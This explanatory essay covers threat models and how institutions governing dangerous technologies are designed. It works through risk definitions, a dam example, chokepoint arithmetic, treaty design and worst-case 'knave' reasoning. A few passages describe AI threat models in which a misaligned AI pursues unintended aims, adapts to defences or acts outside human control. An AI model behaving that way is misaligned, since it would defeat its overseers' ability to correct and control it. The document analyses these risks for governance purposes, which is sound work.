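# Threat models and the design of institutions that govern powerful technologies

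## What is a threat model, and why do institutions rest on one?

A threat model is an explicit description of who or what could cause a harm, their aims and abilities, the steps involved, and the target. Software engineers write threat models for their products, and defence planners write them about rival states. Governments also rely on them, often without using the name, when they regulate technologies that can kill on a large scale: nuclear power, research on dangerous pathogens and, in recent years, advanced AI.

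An institution consists of rules, the body that applies them, and that body's powers and sources of information. A nuclear regulator, for instance, has a statute, a staff, the right to enter plants and reports from plant operators. The value of each depends on where the harm would come from. The right to enter plants does little to prevent theft from a lorry travelling between them.

Specialists acknowledge that the subject's vocabulary is inconsistent. Soon after its founding, the Society for Risk Analysis, a professional association, asked a committee to define "risk". According to a 1997 account by the engineer Stanley Kaplan, reproduced in the textbook chapter *The Words of Risk Analysis*, the committee worked for four years, gave up, and suggested that each author choose a definition and explain it. The society later produced a glossary. *Society for Risk Analysis Glossary* (Aven, Ben-Haim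 and colleagues, 2018) concedes that a single agreed set of definitions is unrealistic and lists seven definitions of risk.

### Hazards, scenarios and risk

A hazard is anything that could cause harm, whether or not anyone intends it, such as a full reservoir or a virus in a laboratory freezer. Risk also depends on the safeguards against that harm. In *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, Kaplan and Garrick (1981) illustrate the difference with a sea crossing. The ocean is a hazard, but the risk of crossing it is great in a rowboat and small on the *Queen Elizabeth*. They argue that better safeguards can reduce risk but never eliminate it.

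Anyone who asks about a risk, they argued, is asking three questions. What can happen? How likely is it? If it does happen, how bad is it? An answer to "what can happen?" is a scenario: a particular course of events that leads from a hazard to a harm. Each scenario *s* gets a probability *p* and a measure of damage *x*, and the risk is the whole set of these triplets:

R = {(s₁, p₁, x₁), (s₂, p₂, x₂), …, (sₙ, pₙ, xₙ)}

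Kaplan and Garrick objected to the common practice of measuring risk as probability multiplied by damage. A one-in-10,000 chance of killing 10,000 people and the certainty of killing one person both come to one expected death, but hardly anyone would treat them alike. They instead ordered the scenarios by damage and plotted, for each level, the probability of suffering at least that much. Because the likelihoods are themselves uncertain, they used a family of these curves.

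In a footnote they removed the likelihoods and called what remained a "hazard", a list of scenarios with the damage each would do. A threat model has roughly the same structure. It contains a detailed answer to "what can happen?", including the actors, their means and the order of events, and usually at least a rough answer to "how bad is it?". It doesn't need an answer to "how likely is it?". Adding estimates of likelihood and severity makes it a risk model.

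A threat model describes a harm to guard against without forecasting that it will happen. A householder who fits a lock has a burglar in mind but isn't predicting a burglary. Safety engineers choose accidents to study in the same way. In *Risk Assessment*, Haugen and Rausand distinguish the reference scenario, which represents a group of accidents that analysts consider likely, from the worst-case scenario, which has the highest consequence that is physically possible. Analysts choose the worst case for its severity, so the objection that it is improbable may be correct without being a reason to leave it out.

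Officials can act on a threat model even without settling how likely an attack is. Analysts can work out how probable the attack would have to be for a proposed defence to pay for itself, and leave officials to judge whether the real probability is higher. The US Department of Homeland Security lists this technique as break-even analysis in its lexicon of risk terms (DHS 2010). In its example, a security measure would have to make an attack a hundred times less likely to justify its cost. The analysts think such a reduction is unlikely, so they reject the measure.

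Institutions still have to consider likelihood, because their money and staff are limited. Kaplan and Garrick pointed out that no risk is acceptable in isolation. People accept risks for their benefits, after comparing them with the alternatives. An official who has a list of threats without likelihoods has no way to choose between guarding a dam and repairing it. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by researchers at SaferAI, argues that estimates without scenarios leave out pathways to harm, while scenarios without estimates cannot support trade-offs. It adds that published estimates for advanced AI mostly cover what an AI model can do, which is only an input to a risk model.

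### Where the term comes from

Military and intelligence analysts have long used the formula threat = capability × intent. Greenhough (2016), a former defence analyst, traced it in *The origin of threat assessment* to what appears to be its source, a 1958 paper by the political scientist J. David Singer, who wrote of *perceived* threat and of *estimated* capability and intent. Because the two factors multiply, removing either one removes the threat. In Greenhough's reading, the Cold War threat vanished through the loss of intent when the Soviet Union fell. Singer was working on disarmament, and he used the formula to argue for an institutional arrangement in which states would hand their weapons to the United Nations for safekeeping.

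Intelligence analysts still usually begin by gathering information about an opponent's intentions and capabilities, according to *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment*, a report by the US National Academies, which advise the government on science.

Computer security supplied the more methodical version. In *Some Early Writing on Threat Modeling*, the security engineer Adam Shostack points to an early attempt at structure in Ed Amoroso's 1994 textbook, the attack tree, which breaks an attacker's goal down into the ways of reaching it. In 1999, Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg wrote down a method at Microsoft that included STRIDE, a checklist of six kinds of attack. In *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft*, Shostack (2008) described how the company later used the method. Engineers draw a diagram of how data moves through a program and mark where it passes between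 parts with different privileges. For each element of the diagram, they ask which of the six kinds of attack could occur and decide what to do about each. Finally, they check that the diagram still matches the code.

The software industry uses threat modelling for practical purposes. SAFECode's *Tactical Threat* (2017), from an association of software companies, describes it as identifying the attacks that a system must resist and the defences it needs. The consultancy guide *The Ultimate Beginner's Guide to Threat Modeling* reduces threat modelling to four questions: what the team is building, how it could fail, how to respond, and whether the team did all this well. None of these questions is about likelihood. Microsoft once added a scoring scheme for risk, but Shostack came to regret it because it produced numbers without defined scales, which made a judgement look like a calculation.

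Both traditions are concerned with an opponent, and many risk analysts reserve the word "threat" for that case. Touzet and colleagues treat threat modelling as the branch of risk modelling that usually involves an adversary who means to do harm. This distinction is not firm, however. Aven and colleagues say that "threat" is used mostly in security, but they accept that one can speak of the threat of an earthquake. DHS distinguishes a threat, which is directed at something, from a hazard, which is not, but its definition of "threat" includes natural occurrences. One European Commission glossary, quoted in the online reference work CIPedia, even defines a threat as a likelihood.

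Writers on AI use the term more broadly still. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field, includes among its threat models misuse, such as a criminal using an AI system to plan a cyberattack, and risks from misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend. It also includes loss of control, in which AI systems act outside anyone's control and control is hard or impossible to regain. Jackson and colleagues observe that security methods like STRIDE assume human attackers whose characteristics stay fairly stable, and make no allowance for an AI system as the attacker.

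The broad usage is better for comparing institutions, since a regulator has to plan for accidents as well as attacks. But it makes it less clear whether the source of harm reacts to the defence, which the narrow usage kept clear. An adaptive adversary changes methods in response to a defence. In an example from DHS, officials put barriers around one of several neighbouring government buildings, and the attackers then pick a building without any. An earthquake doesn't react to defences, but a misaligned AI system might, which makes it hard to place in either of the old categories.

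### One dam, three threats

DHS's *Strategic National Risk Assessment* (2011) sorts the events that could test the United States into natural, accidental and adversarial ones. An imaginary dam above a town shows how much these distinctions matter. The dam faces one natural threat and two adversarial ones.

An outsider who wants to blow up a dam has to choose one, study it, obtain explosives, drive them to the wall and set them off before anyone intervenes. Most of this happens away from the dam, so the police may learn of the plot before the guards do. A disloyal employee skips nearly all of these steps. She has a pass, knows the routine and can open the gates at night or falsify the readings that would warn her colleagues. In a record flood, rain fills the reservoir faster than water can leave through the spillway, the channel that carries the surplus past the dam. The water then runs over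 the top and wears away the ground that supports the dam.

| Threat | Rule | Body | Work of the inspector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider with explosives | No unchecked vehicles near the wall; guards able to hold out until police arrive | Police or a security agency with access to secret intelligence | Stages mock attacks without notice |
| Disloyal employee | Two people to operate the gates; background checks; logs that staff cannot alter | Licensing authority with a say over who works there | Reads logs and staff records, and does not answer to the dam's manager |
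| Record flood | Spillway large enough for a flood of a stated size; low water in the wet season | Dam-safety regulator with engineers and hydrologists | Measures the spillway and compares it with rainfall records |

The bodies differ in scope and evidence as well as expertise. An engineer can assess one dam's spillway largely without considering other dams. Guarding one dam may only divert an attacker to another, so the security agency has to consider all the dams together. DHS notes that analysts usually estimate the chance of a natural disaster from the frequency of past ones, but that the record of rare events such as catastrophic terrorist attacks is generally too thin to give a precise figure.

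DHS's lexicon contains a calculation that fits the dam well, though its figures are only illustrative. A system suffers damage if a natural disaster occurs, with probability 0.2, or if an attack succeeds. An attack succeeds only if someone attempts it (0.05), the staff fail to stop it (0.1) and the security equipment fails (0.3), which gives a probability of 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.0015. The total probability of damage is 1 − (0.8 × 0.9985), or about 0.2012. On these numbers, perfect guards would lower it only to 0.2, so the money would be better spent on the spillway.

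If the attacker is instead an employee who can call off the guards and switch off the alarms, the factors 0.1 and 0.3 drop out, every attempt succeeds, and the probability of damage rises to 1 − (0.8 × 0.95) = 0.24. The fence, the alarms and the number of attempts have not changed. The calculation was sound for an outsider, but it assumed the wrong attacker, and refining the probabilities would not have revealed that error.

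A dam that withstands one of these threats can fail to another, sometimes because of the protection against the first. Requiring two people to operate the gates is a good defence against a disloyal employee, but it keeps the gates shut during a flood if the second operator can't reach the dam. Barriers that stop a truck full of explosives also delay a repair crew. Maps of the area that would flood help the town evacuate, but they also show an attacker which dam to pick. A few measures work against all three threats. Keeping less water behind the dam, for example, reduces the harm to the town whoever or whatever breaks it. But it also leaves less water to supply and generates less electricity every year, so the owner will want to know which threat justifies the loss.

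### The threat model inside every institution

Suppose the government sets up one inspectorate for the dam and staffs it with civil engineers. They visit every spring and may examine the structure and demand rainfall data, but they cannot see staff files or police intelligence. Although no document mentions employees or bombers, the inspectorate has a threat model, which is that dams fail through water and bad concrete. Its inspections would not expose the disloyal employee, even one who showed the engineers round every spring.

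Anyone can recover an institution's unstated threat model by going through its powers and asking what each would detect, in whose hands and at which step. The answer may surprise the institution's founders. Institutions often come out of a recent disaster, a political bargain or a form copied from another ministry, and their founders may have had no threat model in mind. But the claim that an institution rests on a threat model is about what it can notice and stop, which depends on its powers, whatever its founders intended.

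An institution with a broad mandate still rests on a threat model. If a law told the inspectorate to keep the dam safe from all dangers, someone would have to decide whether to hire hydrologists or former detectives and where to send them first. Whoever made the hiring plan would then be setting the threat model. A broad mandate lets the staff change course without a new law, but it also moves the choice of threat model out of public view.

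Writing a threat model down lets outsiders dispute it before the harm occurs. Nuclear regulators do so formally when they set a design basis, the attacks or accidents that a plant must be able to withstand. Critics can always object that a written list is missing something, and no one can prove that it is complete, a difficulty known as the completeness problem. Kaplan and Garrick accepted this objection when critics raised it about a study of reactor accidents. They proposed adding a category for all the scenarios nobody had thought of, and estimating its probability from the fact that none of them had happened yet. The estimate may help a minister choose between a reactor and a coal plant, but it is of little use to a dam inspector deciding whether to start with the spillway or the staff files.

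## How does an anticipated threat become a rule?

A threat model describes a harm, while a rule obliges someone to do something. Officials need an argument to get from one to the other, and they rarely write it out in full. Suppose a government fears that someone will make a poison at home and release it in a crowded station. The poison needs a rare industrial ingredient that only a few companies sell. The government proposes that these companies check every buyer's identity and report suspicious orders to the police. The case for this rule rests on six premises:

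1. A path to the harm exists: someone really could make the poison and release it.
2. Most paths pass through one step, which is buying the ingredient.
3. Sellers can spot or refuse dangerous orders at a bearable cost.
4. The police would act on a report before the release.
5. The rule does no greater harm than the one it prevents.
6. No cheaper measure does as well.

A critic can accept that the threat is real and still reject the rule, because the argument for the rule fails if any of its premises is false. The premises also need different kinds of evidence. A chemist can judge whether the recipe works but has no special knowledge of how quickly the police respond.

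### What supports each premise, and how it fails

The best evidence that a path to harm exists is that someone has already followed it. A new technology may offer no such case, so analysts test single steps and ask experts about the rest. The common mistake is to treat success at one step as success on the whole path. Even if a university laboratory can turn an ingredient into poison, an amateur in a kitchen may spoil every batch. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reports that Meta's safety policy for AI models allows for this gap. Meta tests whether a model can "uniquely enable" an essential part of the path to a catastrophe. If it can, Meta looks for barriers further along that would still prevent the catastrophe. The assessors wanted Meta to set out the individual steps more precisely.

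Analysts can also mistake something that accompanies a harm for its cause. Police might notice that past poisoners bought their ingredients online and demand controls on websites, even though the same companies also sell over the counter. To avoid this, *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance* (2025) recommends that regulators write down how they think a harm arises and ask what evidence would support a different explanation.

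A chokepoint is a step that most paths to the harm must pass through and that someone can observe or block. To show that buying the ingredient is a chokepoint, analysts list the known recipes and then ask capable people to find a way round it. The completeness problem applies to this list too, and the premise usually fails because someone finds a bypass. Proposals to govern AI through the computing power needed for training also assume that this computing power is a chokepoint. A sample memo in *GPS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for automating policy analysis, describes how such a rule could leave the main pathway open if training moves outside the infrastructure it covers.

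Officials can check whether sellers are able to do their part by placing test orders, then counting how many the sellers catch and how many honest customers they wrongly report. The wrong reports may be the larger problem. If ten poisoners a year place orders among 50,000 honest ones, and sellers wrongly flag one honest order in a hundred, the police receive 500 false reports and at most ten true ones.

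Stopping an opponent with more resources also takes stronger measures. A government won't give up after one refusal, as a lone poisoner may. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) argues that measures against well-resourced opponents should make violations many times more expensive, for example by making a prohibited training run take more than 100 times as long.

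In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan (2026) models two countries that agree to pause development of the most advanced AI. Both gain from the pause, but each has an incentive to keep developing the technology in secret. The agreement can last only while the monitoring that deters cheating costs no more than either country gains from cooperating. In Gan's example, it can last 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months, and doubling it rules out an agreement from the start.

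Whether the institution would act in time depends on its habits as well as its powers, and the best evidence comes from exercises and records of past incidents. The usual failure is that officials receive the warning and wait for certainty. Gan's model contains a less obvious failure, in which the time available to respond shrinks even though everyone obeys. Both countries keep adding computer chips during the pause, so a country that cheats later has more computing power and closes the same gap sooner. At the start, the lagging country would need 12 months to catch up with its paused rival, but two years later it would need only 5.74. The agreement requires a response time of at least 6.89 months, so it becomes unsustainable at month 18.9, even if nobody has cheated. Gan assumed the costs and payoffs, so the exact months mean little, but the same mechanism could affect any ban that lets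 parties accumulate the means of breaking it.

A measure against one danger can create another, known as a countervailing risk. Checks on the ingredient might delay a hospital that needs it for a medicine, or push a factory towards a more toxic substitute. Officials tend to miss these effects because they study the path they want to block, and the new risk falls on people elsewhere. In Gan's model, if one country slows its own AI companies while a rival keeps racing, some of the rules that lower the first country's risk of catastrophe raise the risk for the world. The rival has time to catch up when AI systems are already highly capable, and its own development is dangerous too.

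Officials often don't examine the last premise because they compare a proposed rule with doing nothing. Almost any rule that works at all looks good by that standard. Officials should compare the rule with other measures against the same threat, which requires at least rough numbers.

### The arithmetic of a chokepoint

Imagine that twenty people a year set out to poison the station. Half of them find a working recipe and somewhere to use it, a fifth of those obtain the ingredient, and a tenth of those make the poison and release it. The expected number of successful attacks is

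20 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.2 a year,

or one every five years on average. If the checks on buyers cut the chance of obtaining the ingredient from 0.2 to 0.05, the total falls to 0.05 a year, or one attack every twenty years.

Because the figures for the steps are multiplied together, a fourfold cut to any of them has the same effect on the total. Station guards who reduced the last figure from 0.1 to 0.025 would also bring the total down to 0.05. On these figures the government should choose whichever measure is cheaper. Timing could change that choice, since the police have weeks to act on a suspicious order but only minutes to act on a suspicious bag on a platform.

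The calculation so far assumes that attackers ignore the rule. Suppose there is also a cruder poison, made from common chemicals, and an attempt to use it succeeds with probability 0.006. Before the rule, well-informed attackers had no reason to choose it, because the original path succeeded with probability 0.01. The rule lowers that to 0.0025. If half the attackers now switch to the cruder poison, the total is

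(10 × 0.0025) + (10 × 0.006) = 0.085 a year.

The rule still helps, but it has lost almost a quarter of its expected benefit. If all twenty switch, the total is 0.12. If ten give up and the other ten persist with the original poison, it is 0.025. The sellers' records would show the same strict checks in every case, so an evaluator needs to know what people did after they could not buy the ingredient.

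Because attackers can switch methods, the rule is also worth tightening only up to a point. When the chance of obtaining the ingredient is 0.12, both paths succeed with probability 0.006. If attackers always pick the better path, tightening the rule further moves them to the cruder poison without reducing the number of attacks. The money for stricter checks would be better spent on the common chemicals.

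Multiplying the steps has a more serious problem. It is valid only if the people who pass one step are no more likely than anyone else to pass the next. Suppose that two of the twenty attackers are professional chemists who can order through their employer and always pass every step, while the average chances across all twenty are still 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The two chemists account for the entire 0.1 average at the last step, so the other eighteen never pass it. The expected number of successes is now 2 a year, ten times the original figure.

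The same mistake can make a useless rule look effective. If the checks stop every amateur but neither chemist, the average chance of obtaining the ingredient falls from 0.2 to 0.1. An evaluator who multiplies the averages will report that the rule has halved the danger, from 0.2 attacks a year to 0.1, when the true number is still 2.

Analysts make this error when they measure each step separately on a mixed group of people, and they avoid it by following the same people along the whole path. Of the twenty attackers, ten would find a recipe, about 2.9 of those ten would obtain the ingredient, and two of those 2.9 would succeed, which gives the right answer. A test team should therefore attempt the entire path and include people with the skills and access of the most dangerous attackers. Touzet and colleagues report that published attempts to quantify the risks of AI tend to overlook this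 dependence between steps.

### What the threat settles about the design

A rule can control materials, equipment, knowledge, people or organisations, and the best target is usually whichever an attacker would find hardest to replace. The ingredient is a good target because it is rare and physical, and few people or firms have it. Equipment would be a better target if the ingredient were common but only a few firms made the machine that processes it. Controls on knowledge work mainly before publication, because officials cannot recall a recipe from the internet. A chemist at the ingredient factory already has the material and the knowledge, so the rule has to govern people, as it did with the disloyal employee at the dam. If the concern is a leak caused by carelessness at the factory, the rule should cover the organisation's maintenance and training.

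Because attackers will ignore the rule, the duty to comply usually falls on someone law-abiding who controls a step the attack depends on, such as a seller or an employer. A slightly wrong description of that step can put the duty on the wrong party. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic restricted access to a model that it described as able to find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) argues that this finding was about a system, meaning a model that someone had directed in a particular way to do a particular task. Other people can build dangerous systems from widely available parts. On this view, the duty to assess the danger belongs to whoever controls the system and can foresee its behaviour, but current accounts of the AI supply chain have no clear place for the person who assembles the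 system.

How quickly a threat must be detected depends on how much of the path remains after the step that someone can observe. If a poisoner needs six weeks between buying the ingredient and releasing the poison, and the police need two weeks to identify the buyer and search the house, a report must reach them within four weeks of the sale. A quarterly return from the sellers would usually come too late. International nuclear inspectors similarly base their deadlines on the time a state would need to turn its material into a weapon. A leak at the factory could kill workers within minutes, before any outside body could respond, so the rule would have to require automatic shut-off valves.

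Secrecy is useful against an opponent who adapts. If poisoners know that sellers report every order above 500 grams, they will order 499, so the sellers should keep the threshold secret. Secrecy about accidents is harmful, since other factories can't fix a fault they never hear about.

Inspectors who see enough to confirm that a state is complying may also see its military secrets. Gan cites the political scientists Coe and Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare for this reason, though in Gan's own model the only drawback of monitoring is the resources it uses up. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), a paper on competition to build highly capable AI, says that a central research problem is how to show compliance while revealing as little as possible.

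Someone also has to enforce the rule. Police and courts can deal with a home poisoner, but states have no comparable authority above them. *Against racing to AGI* separates verification, which provides information about what others are doing, from enforcement, which makes cheating more costly. A treaty can provide for verification without spelling out enforcement. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which most states have joined, contains no formal provisions for punishment, even though its members face severe enforcement problems. Koremenos (2014) argues that states sometimes leave punishment out on purpose, to stay flexible or to accommodate very different members, with an implicit understanding that punishment remains possible.

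### Do problems of cooperation explain the shape of treaties?

In *The Rational Design of International Institutions*, the political scientists Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal (2001) tried to make this kind of reasoning systematic for agreements between states. They assumed that states design institutions deliberately to advance their joint interests, and asked which cooperation problems would lead to which features. They considered five features: membership (who belongs), scope (which issues the agreement covers), centralisation (whether a single body performs important tasks, such as collecting information or settling disputes), control (votes and vetoes), and flexibility (how easily members can adjust or escape their obligations).

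The result was sixteen conjectures, which they did not derive formally:

| Problem | Features they expected | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Strong incentives to cheat | Fewer members, more issues, more centralisation | Members can keep benefits from outsiders, retaliate on another issue, or let a third party judge |
| Doubt about what others are doing | More centralisation | A central body can collect and interpret information |
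| Doubt about what others want | Fewer members | Costly entry conditions put off states that do not share the aims |
| Doubt about facts or consequences | More centralisation, more power to block decisions, more flexibility | States can pool research and protect themselves against surprises |
| Disputes over who gains | More members, more issues, more flexibility | Wider bargains leave room for compensation, and shorter ones lower the stakes |
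| Many or unequal states | More issues, more centralisation, less control for each state, less flexibility; more say for large contributors | Bargaining among many states is slow, and states that contribute most demand influence |

States that sign a treaty against a secret weapon have strong incentives to cheat and can't be sure what the others are doing. The conjectures therefore suggest that the treaty should have a central inspectorate and cover a wide range of issues. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example, linked issues by offering peaceful nuclear technology to states that gave up nuclear weapons. Koremenos and colleagues add that a state's willingness to accept inspection is informative even before the inspectors find anything. They also expect states to choose some rules partly because those rules are easy to monitor.

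Wider scope can also help limit substitution. In an aviation study they cite, an agreement on air fares worked only if it also stopped airlines from competing through better food or more comfortable seats. The airlines were looking for another way to win passengers, as the poisoners had looked for another poison.

A treaty that relies on its members to punish violations will also fail if none of them is willing to bear the cost. Under the postwar trade agreement GATT, a panel could rule that a state had broken the rules, but the injured state had to retaliate and bear the cost itself.

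The project's contributors compared the conjectures with cases ranging from trade to prisoners of war. In a concluding article, *Rational Design*, Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal (2001) reported that nearly 70 per cent of the findings strongly supported the conjectures and about 11 per cent strongly contradicted them. The clearest failure was the conjecture that strong incentives to cheat lead to restricted membership, which was contradicted by all three studies that addressed it. One reason is that an agreement may need to include the state causing the problem. If German factories pollute a river that flows into the Netherlands, an agreement that leaves Germany out will not clean the water. Similarly, a weapons treaty that excludes the state most likely to build the weapon does little to stop that state.

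The evidence is thinner than those percentages suggest. Duffield (2003), in *The Limits of 'Rational Design'*, counted nine conjectures that appeared in two or fewer of the case studies. Of the eleven that the organisers considered strongly supported, five rested on only one or two cases. Some of the cases also fit poorly with a theory about negotiated agreements, including one about companies choosing between existing ways to settle commercial disputes.

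Duffield's main criticism was that the project began too late in the chain of causes. An enforcement problem depends on states' interests, power and beliefs, yet the framework did not treat any of these as a separate factor. For example, a state considering a secret weapons programme will be more or less tempted to cheat depending on which neighbours it fears and whether an ally will protect it. A new alliance could remove the temptation without making the weapon any less dangerous. A designer who looked only at the technology would then recommend more inspection than the situation required. Duffield also pointed out that states may prefer to adapt an existing institution because creating a new one is costly.

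Alexander Wendt, whom the organisers invited to comment in the same issue, had made a related objection. In *Driving with the Rearview Mirror* he praised the project on its own terms but argued that it did not address rival explanations or deeper, earlier causes. The organisers replied to Duffield in *Moving Forward, One Step at a Time* (2003) that they had deliberately limited the project to explicit, observable arrangements and a few of their properties. That is a reasonable defence of a research project, but it is less help to someone drafting a treaty, who cannot leave out power and interests.

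Even if the conjectures were right, they would not identify a single best design. A treaty can help a state in difficulty through an escape clause, which lets the state suspend an obligation on its own, or through a central body that grants exceptions. Duffield noted that the organisers had no account of when states would choose one over the other. The choice matters greatly for a dangerous technology, because an escape clause that suits a struggling steel industry could give a weapons programme legal cover.

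The project also aimed to explain why institutions take the forms they do, which is separate from whether they prevent harm. Koremenos and colleagues acknowledge that many designs fail because states misunderstand their circumstances or wrongly predict how others will respond. Even if states negotiated a treaty on the rare ingredient with strict inspections and sensible voting rules, poisoners could still switch to the common chemicals.

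## Should institutions be designed for the worst case?

Rules against poisoners also give the police new powers. Under the scheme for the rare ingredient, they receive reports of suspicious orders and may search the buyer's house. A corrupt officer could use a false report to ruin a rival. Designers of institutions therefore also need a threat model of the people who will run them. Worst-case design means choosing rules as if those people, or the people they regulate, will behave as badly as they can.

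### The knave maxim

The Scottish philosopher David Hume gave the best-known statement of this approach in his 1741 essay *Of the Independency of Parliament*. He endorsed a maxim of earlier political writers that whoever designs a constitution should suppose every man "a knave" who cares only for his private interest. He admitted it was strange that a maxim could be true in politics and false in fact, and he explained this by how people act in groups. Honour restrains a person acting alone, but members of a party can count on its approval for whatever serves the party. Assemblies also decide by majority, so if self-interest moves 51 members of a senate of 100, the whole senate acts on it.

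James Madison applied similar reasoning to the proposed American constitution in *The Federalist 51* (1788). "If men were angels, no government would be necessary," he wrote. Since they are not, he argued, a constitution must enable the government to control the people and then oblige it to control itself. He saw elections as the main control on government but also wanted "auxiliary precautions." Each branch should have the legal means to resist the others, and its members should have personal motives for doing so.

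Madison thought that each branch's defences should match the danger of attack from the others. He saw the legislature as the strongest branch of a republic, so he would divide it into two chambers elected in different ways. He thought the weaker executive needed strengthening, but he doubted that an absolute veto was the right way to do it. A president might lack the firmness to use it in ordinary times and might abuse it in a crisis.

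Madison did not expect checks to replace good character. *The Federalist's Heart of Darkness*, a Law & Liberty essay, quotes a later Federalist paper in which he wrote that republican government presupposes more virtue than any other form.

### Why assume worse than the truth?

The economists Brennan and Buchanan (1985), in *Modeling the Individual for Constitutional Analysis*, explain how an assumption can be right for choosing rules even if it describes people inaccurately. Their example is a customer who pays a builder in advance. She checks his reputation and would not hire him if she expected fraud. Her lawyer nevertheless drafts the contract as if the builder were a rogue, because the contract exists to cover that case. How much she should spend on the contract still depends on how likely fraud is.

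Rules that restrain bad officials can also stop good ones from doing something useful. Brennan and Buchanan defended such rules by arguing that people who behave worse than average do more harm than people who behave better than average do good. Suppose half of all monopolists cut output to maximise profit, while the other half produce as much as a competitive industry would. The average cut is then half the profit-maximiser's. With a straight-line demand curve, the loss to society is proportional to the square of the cut. If a profit-maximiser causes a loss of 100, an analyst who studies the average monopolist will predict a loss of 25, but the true average is 50. To get the right answer from one hypothetical monopolist, the analyst would have to assume a cut about 71 per cent as large as the profit-maximiser's.

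The same effect appears in a choice between two rules for officials. The numbers are invented.

| Rule | Result under a decent official | Result under a bad official | Average if 3 per cent are bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | +10 | −200 | 3.7 |
| Tight | +5 | −10 | 4.55 |

The loose rule has an expected value of (0.97 × 10) + (0.03 × −200) = 3.7, and the tight rule has an expected value of (0.97 × 5) + (0.03 × −10) = 4.55. The tight rule is better on average, even though 97 officials in 100 would do more good under the loose one.

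This argument supports a cautious assumption about officials, but not taking the maxim literally. The tight and loose rules do equally well when about 2.6 per cent of officials are bad. At 2 per cent, the loose rule does better, by 5.8 to 4.7. A designer who assumed every official was bad would choose the tight rule even if only one in 10,000 were actually bad, and would give up half the benefit by doing so.

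Brennan and Buchanan expected the share of bad officials to be high. Positions of power attract the people who want power most, much as an auction for a monopoly attracts bidders who plan to exploit it. A few selfish people can also make others act selfishly to protect themselves. In one of their games, a mildly generous player cooperates only if she expects about 90 per cent of the people she meets to do the same.

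Their argument also depends on someone enforcing the tight rule, a weakness that Farrant (2004) identified in *Robust Institutions*. The figure of −10 in the table is correct only if a bad official cannot ignore the rule. If enforcement fails one time in five, and the official then does the full 200 of damage, the average damage by a bad official is 48 and the tight rule yields only 3.41, less than the loose rule. Farrant argues that theorists who refuse to assume public-spirited officials, but assume reliable enforcement, have assumed a public-spirited enforcer.

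*Are Two Knaves Better than One* (Farrant and Paganelli, 2005) argues that Hume avoided this mistake. He thought the House of Commons had enough power to take over the whole British government, but did not because the Crown had many well-paid offices to give away, so individual members gained by supporting the Crown against their own chamber. Hume accepted that critics called this corruption. The arrangement needed no honest referee, but it depended on a balance of interests that nobody had designed.

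### Rules for deviants and rules for compliers

So far the share of bad officials has been the same under both rules, but a tight rule might change it. If decent people leave because they dislike working under suspicion, and the bad share rises to 20 per cent, the tight rule yields (0.8 × 5) + (0.2 × −10) = 2. The loose rule, which keeps the decent officials, still yields 3.7. The tight rule loses its advantage once it pushes the bad share above about 8.7 per cent.

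The philosopher Philip Pettit distinguishes two approaches to design on these grounds. A deviant-centred approach starts from the people most likely to break a rule and sets penalties strong enough to deter them. A complier-centred approach starts from the people who would behave well anyway and tries not to spoil their reasons for doing so. Pettit recommends screening before punishment, by choosing suitable people for a post and limiting what they can do in it. He thinks penalties should then support ordinary compliers, with severe ones reserved for the occasional knave. At the dam, background checks screen the staff, and requiring two people to operate the gates removes a dangerous option without accusing anyone. An employee who gets round both safeguards can be prosecuted.

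Economists call the loss of good motives "crowding out". Bruno Frey argued in 1997 that a constitution for knaves crowds out civic virtue. The legal scholar Adrian Vermeule, in *Optimizing Constitutionalism*, describes several ways this could happen. Penalties might weaken a social norm that already restrained people. People might also take penalties as a sign that cheating is common, which would discourage anyone who complies only when others do. Close monitoring might change who holds office, without changing anyone's character, by putting off public-spirited candidates and leaving the posts to people who don't mind being suspected. Vermeule presents these as possibilities and does not claim to have measured them.

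Some evidence suggests that payments and penalties can weaken people's sense of duty. The economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee asked residents of a Swiss community whether they would accept a nuclear waste store nearby. About half said yes, but the share fell to about a quarter when the question included a yearly payment. Samuel Bowles, also an economist, describes a case closer to the regulation of officials. In 2001 the Boston Fire Department replaced unlimited sick leave with a 15-day limit and docked the pay of anyone who exceeded it. Sick calls on Christmas and New Year's Day rose tenfold over the previous year. The Boston case had no comparison group, and the firefighters may have been protesting against a worse deal rather than losing their sense of duty.

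The most famous experiment, reported by Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) in *A Fine is a Price*, recorded how often parents were late to pick up their children at ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks. After four weeks, six centres chosen at random began charging 10 shekels, less than three dollars, for each child whose parents were at least ten minutes late. A babysitter earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour. The centres dropped the fine at the start of the seventeenth week.

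The six centres averaged 8.0 late pick-ups a week before the fine, 16.4 while it applied, and 18.7 in the four weeks after it ended. The four centres without a fine averaged 10.0, 9.2 and 8.3 over the same periods.

Gneezy and Rustichini explain this mostly by what the parents learned, although many readers take it as proof that the fine replaced guilt with a price. The contract did not mention lateness, so parents could only guess what would happen if they were late too often. The centre might, for example, exclude the child. Once the centres announced the fine, parents concluded that 10 shekels was the worst they faced, and they still believed this after the fine was removed. On this account, the parents' motives need not have changed. Gneezy and Rustichini also thought that a very large fine might well have stopped the lateness.

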